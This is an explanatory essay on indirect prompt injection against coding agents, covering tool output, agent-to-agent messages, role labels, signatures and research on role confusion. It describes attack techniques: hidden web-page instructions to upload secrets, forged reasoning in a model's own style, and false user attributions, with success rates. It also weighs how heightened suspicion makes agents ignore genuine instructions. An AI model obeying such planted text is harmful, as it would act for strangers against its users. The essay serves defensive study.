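# Prompt injection through tool output and through messages relayed between AI agents

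## What an agent reads when it reads its terminal

Prompt injection is text that gets a language model to follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. It was first a weakness of chatbots and similar applications, but it matters more for agents because they act on what they read. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. A coding agent's most important tool is usually the terminal, which returns whatever a command prints to the model as text. That text can include compiler errors, file contents, web pages and notes from other agents. Nothing in it proves who wrote it, so the agent may act on a stranger's instructions or disregard a genuine request from another agent on the same project.

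### One turn of the loop

A language model only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, assembles the text that the model reads, runs the commands that the model requests and feeds back the results. Anthropic's guide for developers, *How tool use works*, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model's context is all the text it is given to produce its next output.

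*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the procedure for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal. The harness keeps a list that begins with general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a message about the sandbox (the limits on which files and network connections a command may use), and a message with the current folder and the type of shell. The user's request comes last. Software then converts the list into tokens, the integers that stand for words and pieces of words, and the model continues the sequence. The model's output is either a reply to the user, which ends the work for now, or a request to use a tool.

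In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in the project's README file, and the model generates a call to the shell command that prints that file. The call is a structured record containing the tool's name, the command, the folder and an identifier for the call. The harness runs the command and appends a record with three fields: a type that marks it as the output of a call, the same identifier, and the printed text. The harness then sends the whole list, including the earlier items, back to the model. The identifier links the text to the command that produced it, but no field records who wrote the text.

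Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a line that a command printed early on stays in the prompt for every later model call, and there can be hundreds. When the prompt grows too long, the harness compacts it. An early version of Codex had the model summarize the conversation, then continued from the summary. A sentence from somebody's file could survive in that summary as part of the model's own prose, without even the label that marked it as tool output. By January 2026, Codex had moved compaction to a server, which returns a shorter list of items that includes an encrypted one.

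Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* includes a sample session that shows how much an agent relies on this returned text. The user asks, in one sentence, for a fix to the failing tests in one file. The model runs the tests and gets back three failures. It reads two files, edits one of them, reruns the tests, sees them pass, and reports to the user. After the user's request, nearly everything that steers the model comes from tool output. Anthropic counts each round trip of call and result as a turn, whereas Bolin uses the word for everything between the user's message and the final reply.

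### What the labels record

The harness, not the model, marks each stretch of the context with a role. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, defines five roles (OpenAI, 2025, October 27 edition). Messages from OpenAI have the role "system", those from the company that built the application have "developer", and those from the end user have "user". The model's own output has the role "assistant", and text that a program generated, such as the result of running code, has "tool".

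Roles also determine which instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's guide to harmony, the format it used to train its gpt-oss models, ranks the roles from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The model's private reasoning has no rank of its own and goes under "assistant", on a separate channel. A tool result begins with a start-of-message marker, followed by a short header with the tool's name in place of the role, and then whatever the tool returned. A file printed in a terminal therefore appears under the name of the terminal tool.

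Anthropic uses a different arrangement, in which the application returns tool results as special blocks inside a user message. Anthropic's development kit emits the same message type for tool results and for anything the user types while the loop is running. The type of the block, rather than the role of the message, marks the text as tool output.

A message's role indicates the channel through which the text came in and the weight that the model should give it. It doesn't always identify who wrote the text. The Model Spec describes the role as the source of a message, but OpenAI's definition of the user role also calls it a catch-all for data that the model should have. Codex, for example, puts its note about the current folder under "user", although no user typed it. Similarly, when a permission setting blocks a command, Anthropic's harness returns its own rejection notice as the tool result,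 in place of the command's output. Tool output therefore has to mean all text that a tool call returns, whoever wrote it.

### A file with three authors

Suppose that two agents, A and B, are working for the same user on a program that uploads files. The user has asked A to get the upload test to pass. B is a peer agent: it works alongside A on another part of the program, and nobody has given it authority over A. Both can write to a file of shared notes in the project folder. A prints the file, and the terminal returns this:

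```
test_upload: FAILED (no reply after 5 seconds)
Please raise the upload timeout to 30 seconds before the next run.
Turn off compression when the files are already compressed.
```

That is all A gets, apart from the tool label and the call identifier. Someone who had watched the file being written could add what is missing.

| Line | Who wrote it | How it reached A |
|---|---|---|
| The test result | The test program | The program added its result to the file, and A printed the file |
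| The request about the timeout | Agent B | B left the note for A, and A printed the file |
| The advice about compression | An unknown person, on a web page about uploads | B fetched the page and copied the sentence into the file, and A printed the file |

All of this is relayed text, meaning text that one party wrote and that reaches the agent through another party or a tool. The advice about compression passed through the most steps. B first received it as tool output, labelled as coming from B's own web tool. When B copied the sentence into the notes, the label stayed in B's context and the sentence became part of B's own writing. A then received it under a different tool's label. No one attacked or lied, but the sentence's provenance, meaning the record of who wrote it and who passed it on, stayed in B's history and was not copied into the file.

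Agent A can guess where text came from by how it is written. Test programs have a recognisable style, and a word like "please" suggests that a colleague wrote the text, but anyone who can write to the file can imitate both.

### Delivered messages and fetched text

B's request might instead have reached A through the harness. If one harness runs both agents, it can insert B's message into A's context, labeled as coming from B, without any command from A. Harnesses already insert their own text in a similar way. Bolin describes how Codex appends a developer message when the sandbox rules change mid-session, and a user message when the current folder changes. The designers of each harness have to decide what label a peer's message should get and how much authority it should carry.

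The two routes give A different evidence about where the text came from. When a message is delivered to A, the harness handles the transfer and can record the sender's name. When A fetches a note, the harness can record only that a command ran and printed some characters. B could sign the note, but a typed signature is part of the file's text and doesn't prove who wrote it.

The label on the delivered message would identify B as the sender, but not the source of any text B relayed. If B had pasted in the advice about compression, the stranger's sentence would have arrived under B's name and looked more trustworthy than it did in the notes. Knowing the sender also doesn't settle whether A should do what the message asks, since B is a colleague whose requests can be sensible without being orders.

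### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

An agent's principals are the parties whose instructions it should follow, normally its user and the operator who deployed it. Prompt injection gets the agent to treat someone else's instructions as if they came from a principal. The injection is direct if the attacker gives the text to the model, for instance by typing it into a chat window, and indirect if the text is in material that the agent reads later. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides, lists files, issue reports, web pages, emails and tool output as places where indirect injections can appear. Agents that work in a terminal are exposed mainly to the indirect kind, because little of what they read comes from their user.

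Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, make the same distinction between direct and indirect injection. They point out that when the target is an agent, the injected text can affect which tool the model picks next, what values it puts into the call and how it interprets earlier results. An agent that falls for an injection may therefore run a command, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would.

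A definition also has to handle sentences like the one about compression, which is phrased as an order although its author had never heard of A. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes indirect injection as embedded instructions that influence an agent "beyond the authority granted to that content". This definition rightly makes authority the test, so the text needs neither the form of a command nor a malicious author. The UT Austin slides also allow that text that steers an agent can originate by accident as well as by attack. If A turns compression off because the file contains an instruction to do so, a stranger has directed its work. If A treats the sentence as a claim about uploads, checks whether the project's files are in fact compressed, and concludes that the change would help the user, it has only learned something. Both may end in the same edit,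 which makes an injection hard to recognise from the agent's actions alone. A deliberate attacker uses the same path as the harmless sentence, but writes the web page with agents in mind.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. That May, Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection", and a Twitter user wrote of a "prompt-injection attack". The programmer Simon Willison came up with the term independently in September and popularized it. The attacks discussed then were direct. A developer would write an instruction, such as to translate whatever followed, and the application would add the user's text after it. If that text contained its own instruction, the model might follow that one instead. Willison distinguished this from jailbreaking, which aims to get past a model's safeguards. In 2023 Kai Greshake and co-authors described indirect prompt injection,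 in which a model treats outside content as the user's instructions, and reported successful attacks on several models, including GPT-4.

### Instructions that belong in tool output

Under the Model Spec, tool output has "no authority" by default, and the model should treat any instructions in it as information. But a coding agent must still act on some of those instructions to be useful. Error messages often include the fix, such as a missing package to install or a setting to change, and a README file is largely a list of things to do. The agent should also respect a rejection notice from the harness, which is a kind of instruction.

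OpenAI therefore lets users delegate authority to text that the agent reads. A user can do this explicitly, by telling the agent to follow the steps on a certain page, or implicitly. For example, a user who asks for a new feature expects the agent to act in line with the project's README, relevant code comments and AGENTS files, in which developers leave directions for coding agents. In other cases the model has to judge. It should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that the user clearly intends and that carry little risk. If an instruction may be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user. Otherwise it should make its best guess and tell the user what it assumed.

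The assistant should still use this judgement when the user has told it where to find instructions. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user sends the assistant to an internal company wiki for new security procedures, but an intruder has added an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. The assistant should stop and ask before going further. All this describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, and the company states in the same document that its deployed models do not yet fully match it.

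The guidance works fairly well for B's request. A longer timeout is relevant to the failing test, has little downside and is easy to undo, so A can make the change and mention it to the user. The advice about compression is harder to handle. The model should decide how far to trust a piece of tool output by considering which call produced it and how much the user is likely to know about and control its contents. An instruction file in the current folder deserves more trust than a stray text file among the downloads, and a random web page deserves none. By that standard, a file of shared notes in the project folder seems trustworthy, even though one of its lines came from a random web page. A would judge the file as a whole and trust that line as much as the rest.

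## Why plain text cannot prove who wrote it

Agent A has trouble with the shared notes because of the form in which a terminal delivers text, so a more careful reader would have the same trouble. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed completely. Language models have no equivalent fix, and digital signatures solve only part of the problem.

### No field for an author

A program that prints to a terminal sends a sequence of bytes, which other software turns into characters. The bytes can encode letters, line breaks and colours, but the format has no place for an author. The operating system keeps some information about each file, such as the account that owns it. A command that prints the file leaves that out, and knowing the owner would hardly help if A and B both work under their user's account. Git, the most common version control software, keeps a name beside each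 line of a project, but whoever commits a change can set that name to anything. A commit by B would also put B's name on the stranger's sentence.

The writer can instead put a name in the text, as a header or a pair of tags around each contribution, but anyone who controls part of the text can type the same characters. If every contributor to the notes used a heading, the web page about uploads could contain a copy of B's heading. Once the copied heading was in the file, A would find two sections under B's name and could not tell from the file which one B wrote.

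The harness can do better because it adds its markers after the text arrives. But Pant, Lohani and Kumar point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) that these markers belong to the same vocabulary as the rest of the prompt, so an attacker can include them in the text. This works only if the software converts the typed characters to the real marker token. A harness that always encodes them as ordinary letters prevents an exact forgery, though an imitation may still mislead the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters and role labels as useful engineering that does "not create a hard security boundary".

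Even a label that nobody can forge covers the whole output. The harness can't label the parts separately because it has only the command and the bytes that came back, which don't show where one author's text stops and another's begins. With access to B's history, which contains both the fetched page and the note B wrote afterwards, software could compare the two and find the copied sentence.

That comparison fails when B paraphrases what it read. If B had written that compressing these files probably wastes time, no phrase in the note would match the page, even though the page was the reason for the note. A complete log would show that B read the page first, which makes the page a possible source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, distinguishes influence from support, because a tool output can influence a decision without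 justifying it. A log of reads and writes can't by itself show whether the page influenced B's note or gave B a good reason to write it.

### Why databases could fix this

Older telephone switches took their control signals over the same line as the caller's voice, so a person who whistled the right tones could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that Signaling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. The same article traces many other security holes, including SQL injection, to the mixing of data with commands.

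SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by name and builds each command by joining a fixed piece of SQL to whatever the visitor typed. A visitor can type a name, then punctuation that ends the name, then some SQL. The database's parser, which works out the structure of a command, treats the extra text as part of the command, and the database runs it.

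A prepared statement, also called a parameterised query, prevents SQL injection. The program first sends the command with a placeholder where a name will go. The database parses the command and fixes its structure before the program supplies the name. Since the name never goes through the parser, the database treats any SQL in it as part of the name.

Applications built on language models usually join the developer's prompt and the data end to end, which is unsafe. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the prompt, and d is the data. In its example, p asks the model to fix every relevant issue in a bug report, and d is the report, where an attacker can also write instructions.

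According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". In December 2025 David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because people with experience in web security may expect the same kind of fix. A database handles instructions and data differently, so engineers can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training a model to rank instructions above data, or marking the data, adds a distinction that the underlying mechanism doesn't have. He concluded that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be.

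A prepared statement works because the database has settled what the command is before the data arrives. A model has no such moment. Whether a sentence acts as an instruction depends on the same computation that reads the sentence. Pant and his co-authors locate the problem in attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes a new one. In simplified form, the result is a weighted sum with two parts:

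h = Σ (over trusted tokens) αⱼvⱼ + Σ (over untrusted tokens) αⱼvⱼ

Here vⱼ is a list of numbers that represents token j, and αⱼ is the weight the model gives it. Setting every weight in the untrusted part to zero would block an injection, but it would also stop the model from reading the file.

A customer's name should never change which command the shop's database runs, but a coding agent has to act on some of what its tools return. If tool output could never affect which action the agent chose, the agent would be safe from the notes, but it couldn't repair the test.

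The NCSC's post therefore recommends ordinary software that limits what the system can do, whatever the model decides. Later official advice has kept that emphasis. The NCSC and its counterparts in four other countries back NCSC New Zealand's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), published on 1 May. The NCSC's summary of that guidance warns against giving agents overly broad access to data and tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that in August the NCSC again called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls.

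### The confused deputy

David C prefers to compare prompt injection to an older problem, the confused deputy, in which a program with special permissions uses them on behalf of someone who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, in which he tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory. The staff gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so it could record usage statistics. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user learned the name of the billing file and entered it. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite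 the billing records.

Hardy argues that the fault arose because the compiler holds authority from two sources, the user who runs it and its own permission, and "has no way to keep them apart". He also finds problems with the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write in other directories, but users had good reasons to ask it to write there. It could check for the name of the billing file, but that was not the only sensitive file, and someone would have to update the list of sensitive files whenever the directory changed.

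Agent A similarly uses the user's authority while reading text that other people wrote. If it obeys the advice about compression, it uses that authority on the stranger's behalf. The stranger needs no access to the project, just as the Tymshare user needed no permission to write to the billing file.

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would hold its own for the statistics. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. This works because the compiler's code handles the two files separately, so a programmer can specify which capability to use for each. A's requests arrive together in one text, and nothing in a command the model generates identifies the sentence that prompted it. David C calls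 language models "inherently confusable" deputies because he thinks developers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk with a language model.

He does pass on one simple rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes information from some party should drop to that party's privileges. An agent that reads emails from strangers would then have no access to powerful tools. The rule is sound, but applying it requires knowing who the party is. If the harness assumes the notes may contain text from the open web, A drops to a stranger's privileges and cannot raise the timeout as B asked. If it assumes B wrote them, A can act on the stranger's advice with B's privileges.

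### What a signature would prove

A typed name doesn't show who wrote a message or whether anyone has altered it, so agents could sign their messages digitally. Agent B would hold a private key, which is a secret number, and software would use it to compute a signature from the exact bytes of a message. Anyone with the matching public key could then check the signature. If the check succeeds, someone with B's private key signed the message and nobody has altered it since.

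The harness should run the check and report the result under its own label. If A learned the result from a line in the notes, it would again be relying on text that anyone could type. Even a properly run check gives mixed results in the case of A and B:

| What happened | Result of the check on the note |
|---|---|
| A stranger wrote a note and typed B's name under it | Fails |
| A stranger changed B's note after B had signed it | Fails |
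| B copied the advice about compression from the web page and signed the note | Passes |
| B believed a false claim on the page and signed a note about it in its own words | Passes |
| An intruder's program ran under B's account and used B's key | Passes |

The signature stops a forger from inventing or altering a note. It doesn't protect against the copied advice, because B really did send it, or against a note that B wrote after the page deceived B. B would stand by that note, but the stranger still decided its content. An attacker can also take a request that B signed last week for a different task and put it back in the file. It will pass unless the signed text includes a date and the task it belongs to.

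In their provenance survey, Wang and colleagues distinguish how a record came into being from how well it is protected against modification. A signature protects against modification, but A's question about the compression advice concerns how the note came into being. Even that protection is uncommon. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident records in the 71 works they reviewed, though they chose those works by following citations and don't claim to have covered the field.

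If the website signed its pages, B could copy a whole signed passage into the notes with its signature, and A's harness could check which site had published it. If B shortened or reworded the passage, the site's signature would no longer match, and only B's would remain. The harness could also sign the output of every command it runs, which would prove that the command printed those bytes but not who wrote the lines in the file.

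A signature also doesn't oblige A to do what B asks. But if A knows B sent the request, it can apply a rule about B instead of guessing the sender from the writing style, and the user knows to check B first if the request turns out badly.

### Two ways to get it wrong

An agent that can't tell who wrote an instruction can make two errors. It can obey a planted instruction, which someone without authority inserted to steer it, or ignore a genuine one that its principals would want it to follow, such as B's request for a longer timeout. Attack success rates measure only the first error. The second shows up as unfinished work, so an agent that ignored every instruction would still get a perfect security score.

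Making an agent more suspicious of planted instructions can also make it ignore more genuine ones. In an invented example, an agent meets 1,000 instructions in its tool output, 10 planted and 990 genuine. If it follows 90% of the genuine instructions and 5% of the planted ones, it ignores 99 genuine instructions and obeys 0.5 planted ones on average. If its developers then make it more suspicious, so that it follows 50% of the genuine instructions and 1% of the planted ones, it ignores 495 genuine instructions and obeys 0.1 planted ones on average.

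The change prevents 0.4 injections at the price of 396 more ignored instructions, or 990 for each injection prevented. It pays only if obeying one planted instruction does more than 990 times as much harm as ignoring one genuine one. A leaked password could easily pass that mark, while needlessly disabled compression would not. With p as the planted share, the break-even point is

(1 − p)/p × (fall in genuine instructions followed)/(fall in planted instructions obeyed)

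which here comes to 99 × 0.40/0.04 = 990. If 100 of the 1,000 instructions were planted, the same change would pay at a ratio of 90. The right degree of suspicion therefore depends on where the agent works and what it is able to damage. The same settings can be sensible for an agent that reads the open web and wasteful for one that reads only its own team's files.

Averages also make the agent look safer than it is when an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 64%. With a 1% chance per attempt, it would be 18%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker can reuse wording that works.

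Hardy's colleagues faced a version of this trade-off with their rules for opening files. Every permission they added opened a hole in some program that had been secure, while adding restrictions broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote the conditions down, they took fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Unlike the operating system, an agent can ask the user. That helps with rare and dangerous requests, but a user who has to approve hundreds of small ones will stop reading them carefully.

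An agent must trade off following genuine instructions against rejecting planted ones only as long as its ability to tell them apart stays the same. With better evidence about where instructions come from, it could follow more genuine instructions and fewer planted ones. The dispute over whether prompt injection is permanent is about how much that evidence can improve.

### Is the flaw permanent?

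The most ambitious argument for permanence is the paper by Pant and his co-authors, a preprint by three independent researchers. They imagine an ideal judge who sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to decide whether the text came from a trusted source. If both kinds are equally common, the judge's lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same representations with the same frequencies, and 1 if they never produce the same representation. At a distance of 0.9, even the ideal judge is wrong 5% of the time.

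A word is converted to the same numbers whoever typed it, so developers' and users' text is certain to overlap somewhat where it enters the model. Depending on the tokenizer, between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in a collection of developers' prompts also occurred in users' chat messages. Deeper in the network, where a token's representation also reflects the surrounding text, the paper assumes there is overlap and supports this with measurements on one small model. It also argues that because an attacker can phrase or encode the same request in endless ways, and training covers only a finite number of them, no defence inside such a model can guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

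That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The last step of the proof goes from the lack of a guarantee to the claim that the model fails, which doesn't follow. The security property is also an odd fit. It requires that decisions such as refusing a request or calling a tool stay the same when only the encoding of the untrusted text changes, so a model that obeyed every planted instruction, however encoded, would satisfy it. In the paper's tests of five known kinds of attack on two models, both models refused every time, although the injected text did change the length and wording of some answers.

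There is also a simpler argument, which doesn't rely on the theorem, that the vulnerability is permanent. An agent has to let what it reads affect what it does, untrusted text can imitate any trusted source, and the attacker can keep revising. Experience up to 2025 was consistent with this argument. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." But he was describing the systems of the time, and a redesign might fix the problem, as it did for telephone switches.

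The case for a real separation between trusted and untrusted text starts with the theorem's exceptions. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that processes the two in separate networks, or to one whose attention blocks untrusted text from the computations that control its actions. It also doesn't apply to systems in which ordinary software outside the model decides which actions to allow. Pant and his co-authors cite ASIDE, a method that gives instructions and data different internal representations from the first layer on, as an early example of this separation. The *Lifecycle* survey lists other options, including typed regions of the context and blocks of data that cannot act as instructions.

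Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) built and tested one such design in *Multi-Stream LLMs*. Their models give each role its own stream of tokens. At every step, the model reads one token from each input stream and writes one to each output stream. The software adds a learned set of numbers to each token to identify its stream. An attacker who controls only the text can't set those numbers, and so can't forge this label the way they could forge a delimiter.

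For the security tests, the researchers trained multi-stream and single-stream versions of two small models, with 7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Both versions learned from the same ordinary instruction data, which contained no examples of attacks and was joined into one stream for the single-stream version. On one benchmark of indirect injection, the attack success rate was 76.0% for the larger single-stream model and 42.2% for its multi-stream version. For the smaller model, it fell from 80.7% to 41.9%. An agent can also lower this rate by refusing more requests, but a combined score for safety and helpfulness rose as well. The multi-stream models therefore seem better at telling attacks from legitimate requests, following fewer of the former and refusing fewer of the latter.

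In the remaining 42% of cases, the label was genuine and the attack still succeeded. Each stream can still draw on earlier content in the others, which is necessary for the model to use what it reads, and the model has to learn from examples how much authority each stream carries. On Gandalf, a game in which the attacker can try repeatedly to extract one secret, attacks on the multi-stream models succeeded more than 95% of the time. The models were small and trained on little data, so larger ones may do better. The researchers suggest one-way connections between streams as a next step, which would come closer to the hard separation that the theorem does not cover.

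People also read one stream of text, and they mostly cope with forged letters despite having no guarantee of spotting them. Supporters of training alone can argue that a model might likewise become good enough for many jobs. But an office worker who doubts a letter can telephone the sender, and a firm can require a second person to approve a large payment. These safeguards are outside the reader, and the NCSC's advice would likewise put a model's safeguards outside the model.

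The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest. David C writes about current models, and Pant and his co-authors exempt designs that enforce a separation. If engineers can build a reliable separation that still lets the agent use what it reads, the flaw is in current models, not in language models in general. None of these published results shows that they can, but the multi-stream experiment gives some reason to keep trying.

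Every design of this kind relies on the harness to put each piece of text in the right stream or region, but the harness can sort text only by the information it has. When an agent reads the shared notes through a terminal, the harness has a record only that the text came from a command. It would therefore put the test result, B's request and the stranger's advice together in the stream reserved for tool output, under one label that nobody could forge. Agents that read a terminal would also need a way to tell who wrote each part of that output.

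## Experiments on how models judge who is speaking

A harness can mark tool output with a label that outsiders can't forge, but the label protects the agent only if it changes how the model treats the text. Some researchers have tested this by observing how models respond to misplaced instructions, others by examining the models' internal activations.

### Instructions in the wrong place

Egor Zverev and co-authors proposed a behavioural measure in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024). Their dataset has 9,160 pairs of an instruction and a text to apply it to. They add an unrelated instruction to each pair, once beside the real instruction and once inside the text, and check each time whether the model carries it out. The separation score is

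(added instructions followed beside the real one but not inside the text) / (added instructions followed beside the real one)

Suppose a model follows 900 added instructions when they appear next to the real instruction, and 540 of them when they appear inside the text. It doesn't follow the other 360 inside the text, so it scores 360/900, or 40%.

The models of the time scored between 13.3% (Phi-3) and 73.2% (the 2-billion-parameter Gemma). Larger models did no better. GPT-4 scored below GPT-3.5, and the 7-billion-parameter Gemma scored below the 2-billion-parameter version. The test put instructions in the system prompt and data in the user prompt, which the paper describes as only a proxy. Some of the failures may have occurred because developers train models to obey users.

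A behavioural score also doesn't show why a model followed an instruction in a file. The model may have mistaken the instruction for a user's request, or it may have correctly identified it as file text and followed it anyway. Clearer labels might prevent the mistake, but a model that reads the labels correctly and ignores them needs different training.

### Reading the role from inside the model

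Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tried to distinguish between these explanations. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from those numbers. Training a probe on ordinary conversations to predict who is speaking would not help here, because users mostly ask and models mostly answer, so the probe could score well from wording alone.

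The researchers therefore removed wording as a clue. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five role labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. That made 1,250 sequences for each model, about 1.28 million tokens. They added filler so that position would not give the role away, and they left out the hidden states of the labels themselves. The probe had to predict the label from the hidden state h of a single token:

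P(role r | h) = exp(wᵣ·h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ·h + bₛ)

The probe learns weights w and offsets b, and the sum runs over all roles. Because the same passage appears under every label, the probe can only tell the roles apart by the label's effect on the hidden state. The paper calls the resulting probability for reasoning "CoTness" (after "chain of thought") and the one for user text "Userness", or more plainly, the "reasoning score" and "user score".

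The researchers first tested the probe on a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, while the user's text scored 3% and the model's replies 5%. When they deleted every label, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation under the user label, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text. The probe had learned only how labels affect hidden states, yet it responded to how the text was written.

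They repeated the test on four open models with 200 conversations, this time putting everything under the tool label, where a command planted in a web page would appear.

| Model | User's text, correct label: user score | User's text, tool label: user score | User's text, tool label: tool score | Model's own replies, tool label: assistant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% | 85.1% |
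| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% | 90.4% |

Ye et al. conclude that a role's label and its typical style shift the hidden state in the same direction, and that style has the larger effect. They call the result role confusion. Position can have a similar effect. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the context scored close to 100% as system text even without a label, while a correctly labelled system prompt starting at token 100 scored about 5%.

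The label does have some effect, lowering the user scores by 3 to 12 points. Later computation could in principle use that difference, or use information about the label that lies in a direction the probe doesn't measure. The finding about reasoning also holds for fewer models than the one about users. In a June 2026 write-up, Ye and colleagues report that every model they tested clearly distinguished user text from assistant text, but fewer kept reasoning distinct, and gpt-oss-20b was unusually good at it.

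### Imitated reasoning as an attack

A model writes out its reasoning so that it can act on the conclusions later without working them out again. If it identifies its own reasoning by style, it should give the same trust to an outsider's text that imitates that style. Ye and colleagues tested this by having a second model imitate the target model's reasoning style in a short passage justifying a forbidden act. They then put the passage in a user's message or a web page.

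In the agent version, the agent had a shell and a file of secrets and was asked to summarize a Wikipedia page. Text hidden in the page told it to upload the secrets. Across 100 pages, most models attempted the upload 0–2% of the time, while gpt-oss-20b attempted it 26% of the time. Adding imitated reasoning raised the rate to 56–70% for every model.

The added passage also contained an argument, which might have explained the attack's success. The researchers tested this on 313 harmful chat requests. Absurd justifications, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, succeeded about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). But when a model rewrote the argument in ordinary prose, success fell from 61% to 10%.

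They also changed one feature of style at a time on gpt-oss-20b:

| Change to the imitated reasoning | Reasoning score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| Replace "we" and "us" | 75% | 58% |
| Replace the phrase "The user" | 65% | 42% |
| Turn clipped fragments into full sentences | 42% | 26% |
| Remove all of the style | 20% | 10% |

This style ablation shows that wording affects attack success, since the researchers changed the wording and success changed with it, but it doesn't show how. Plain prose might lower success by making the passage look less like reasoning, as the paper argues, or by making a bogus rule easier to spot. The researchers also rewrote only chat messages, and the paper has no matching ablation for tool output.

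*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) appears to conflict with this result. It found that forged reasoning reworded to evade a detector still succeeded 98–100% of the time on GPT models and 44% of the time on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, so forged reasoning clearly doesn't depend on one exact manner of writing. The two findings can both be true, because rewording to evade a detector is different from removing the reasoning style.

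### What the correlations add

Ye and his co-authors also report that role confusion, measured before the model produces any tokens, predicts whether an attack will succeed. Among 626 chat attacks, those with the lowest reasoning scores succeeded 9% of the time and those with the highest succeeded 90% of the time. This evidence is only partly independent of the ablation, because half of the 626 attacks were the rewritten passages, which the ablation had already shown to fail.

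The second correlation is more informative. The researchers fixed one command to upload secrets and wrote 212 frames around it. Some frames attributed the text to the user or a tool, some copied the formatting of other models, and some were filler. In 1,000 attempts against gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. Frames that attributed the text to the user made up 24% of the set and all of the top 5% by user score. An unsupported claim of authorship in a web page was enough to change the model's hidden state for the command that followed.

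The user score also predicted success in a regression that controlled for the role each frame declared. Its coefficient was 6.01, so a rise of 10 percentage points in the score went with odds of success about 1.8 times as high (e^0.601).

Still, the researchers never altered a hidden state, so an official-looking frame could raise both the user score and the success rate without one causing the other. Perceived role also can't fully explain the results, since user-style text kept a high user score under the tool label in all four probed models, yet most models in the agent test almost never obeyed the plain command. Ye and his co-authors attribute that resistance to models having memorized familiar attacks. This is a reasonable guess and fits the jump in success rate with an unfamiliar attack, but they didn't test it directly.

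### Editing the hidden state

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) intervened on older models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first tested whether a model registers that a command is meant to be carried out or only read. Their prompts paired the same command with a request either to execute it or to summarize a note containing it. Both versions came in a user message, so "role" here means the command's place in the task rather than its chat label.

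The researchers scored their probe by AUROC, the chance that a random example of one kind gets a higher score than a random example of the other (0.5 is guessing). The probe reached 0.92 on both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and role after training. A classifier that saw only features such as length, position and punctuation got 0.51. So these models do represent the difference between an instruction and data when the user's request makes it plain, and role confusion can't mean that a model has only style to judge by.

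The researchers made the edits during attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplace tasks for testing agents. At a chosen token, they reduced the hidden state's component along a chosen direction, then let the model continue. On Qwen, the attack success rate fell from 84% to 31% when they edited the hidden state at the last token before the agent acted, and to 28% when they edited it at the injected text. Editing it at a random token left the rate at 83%.

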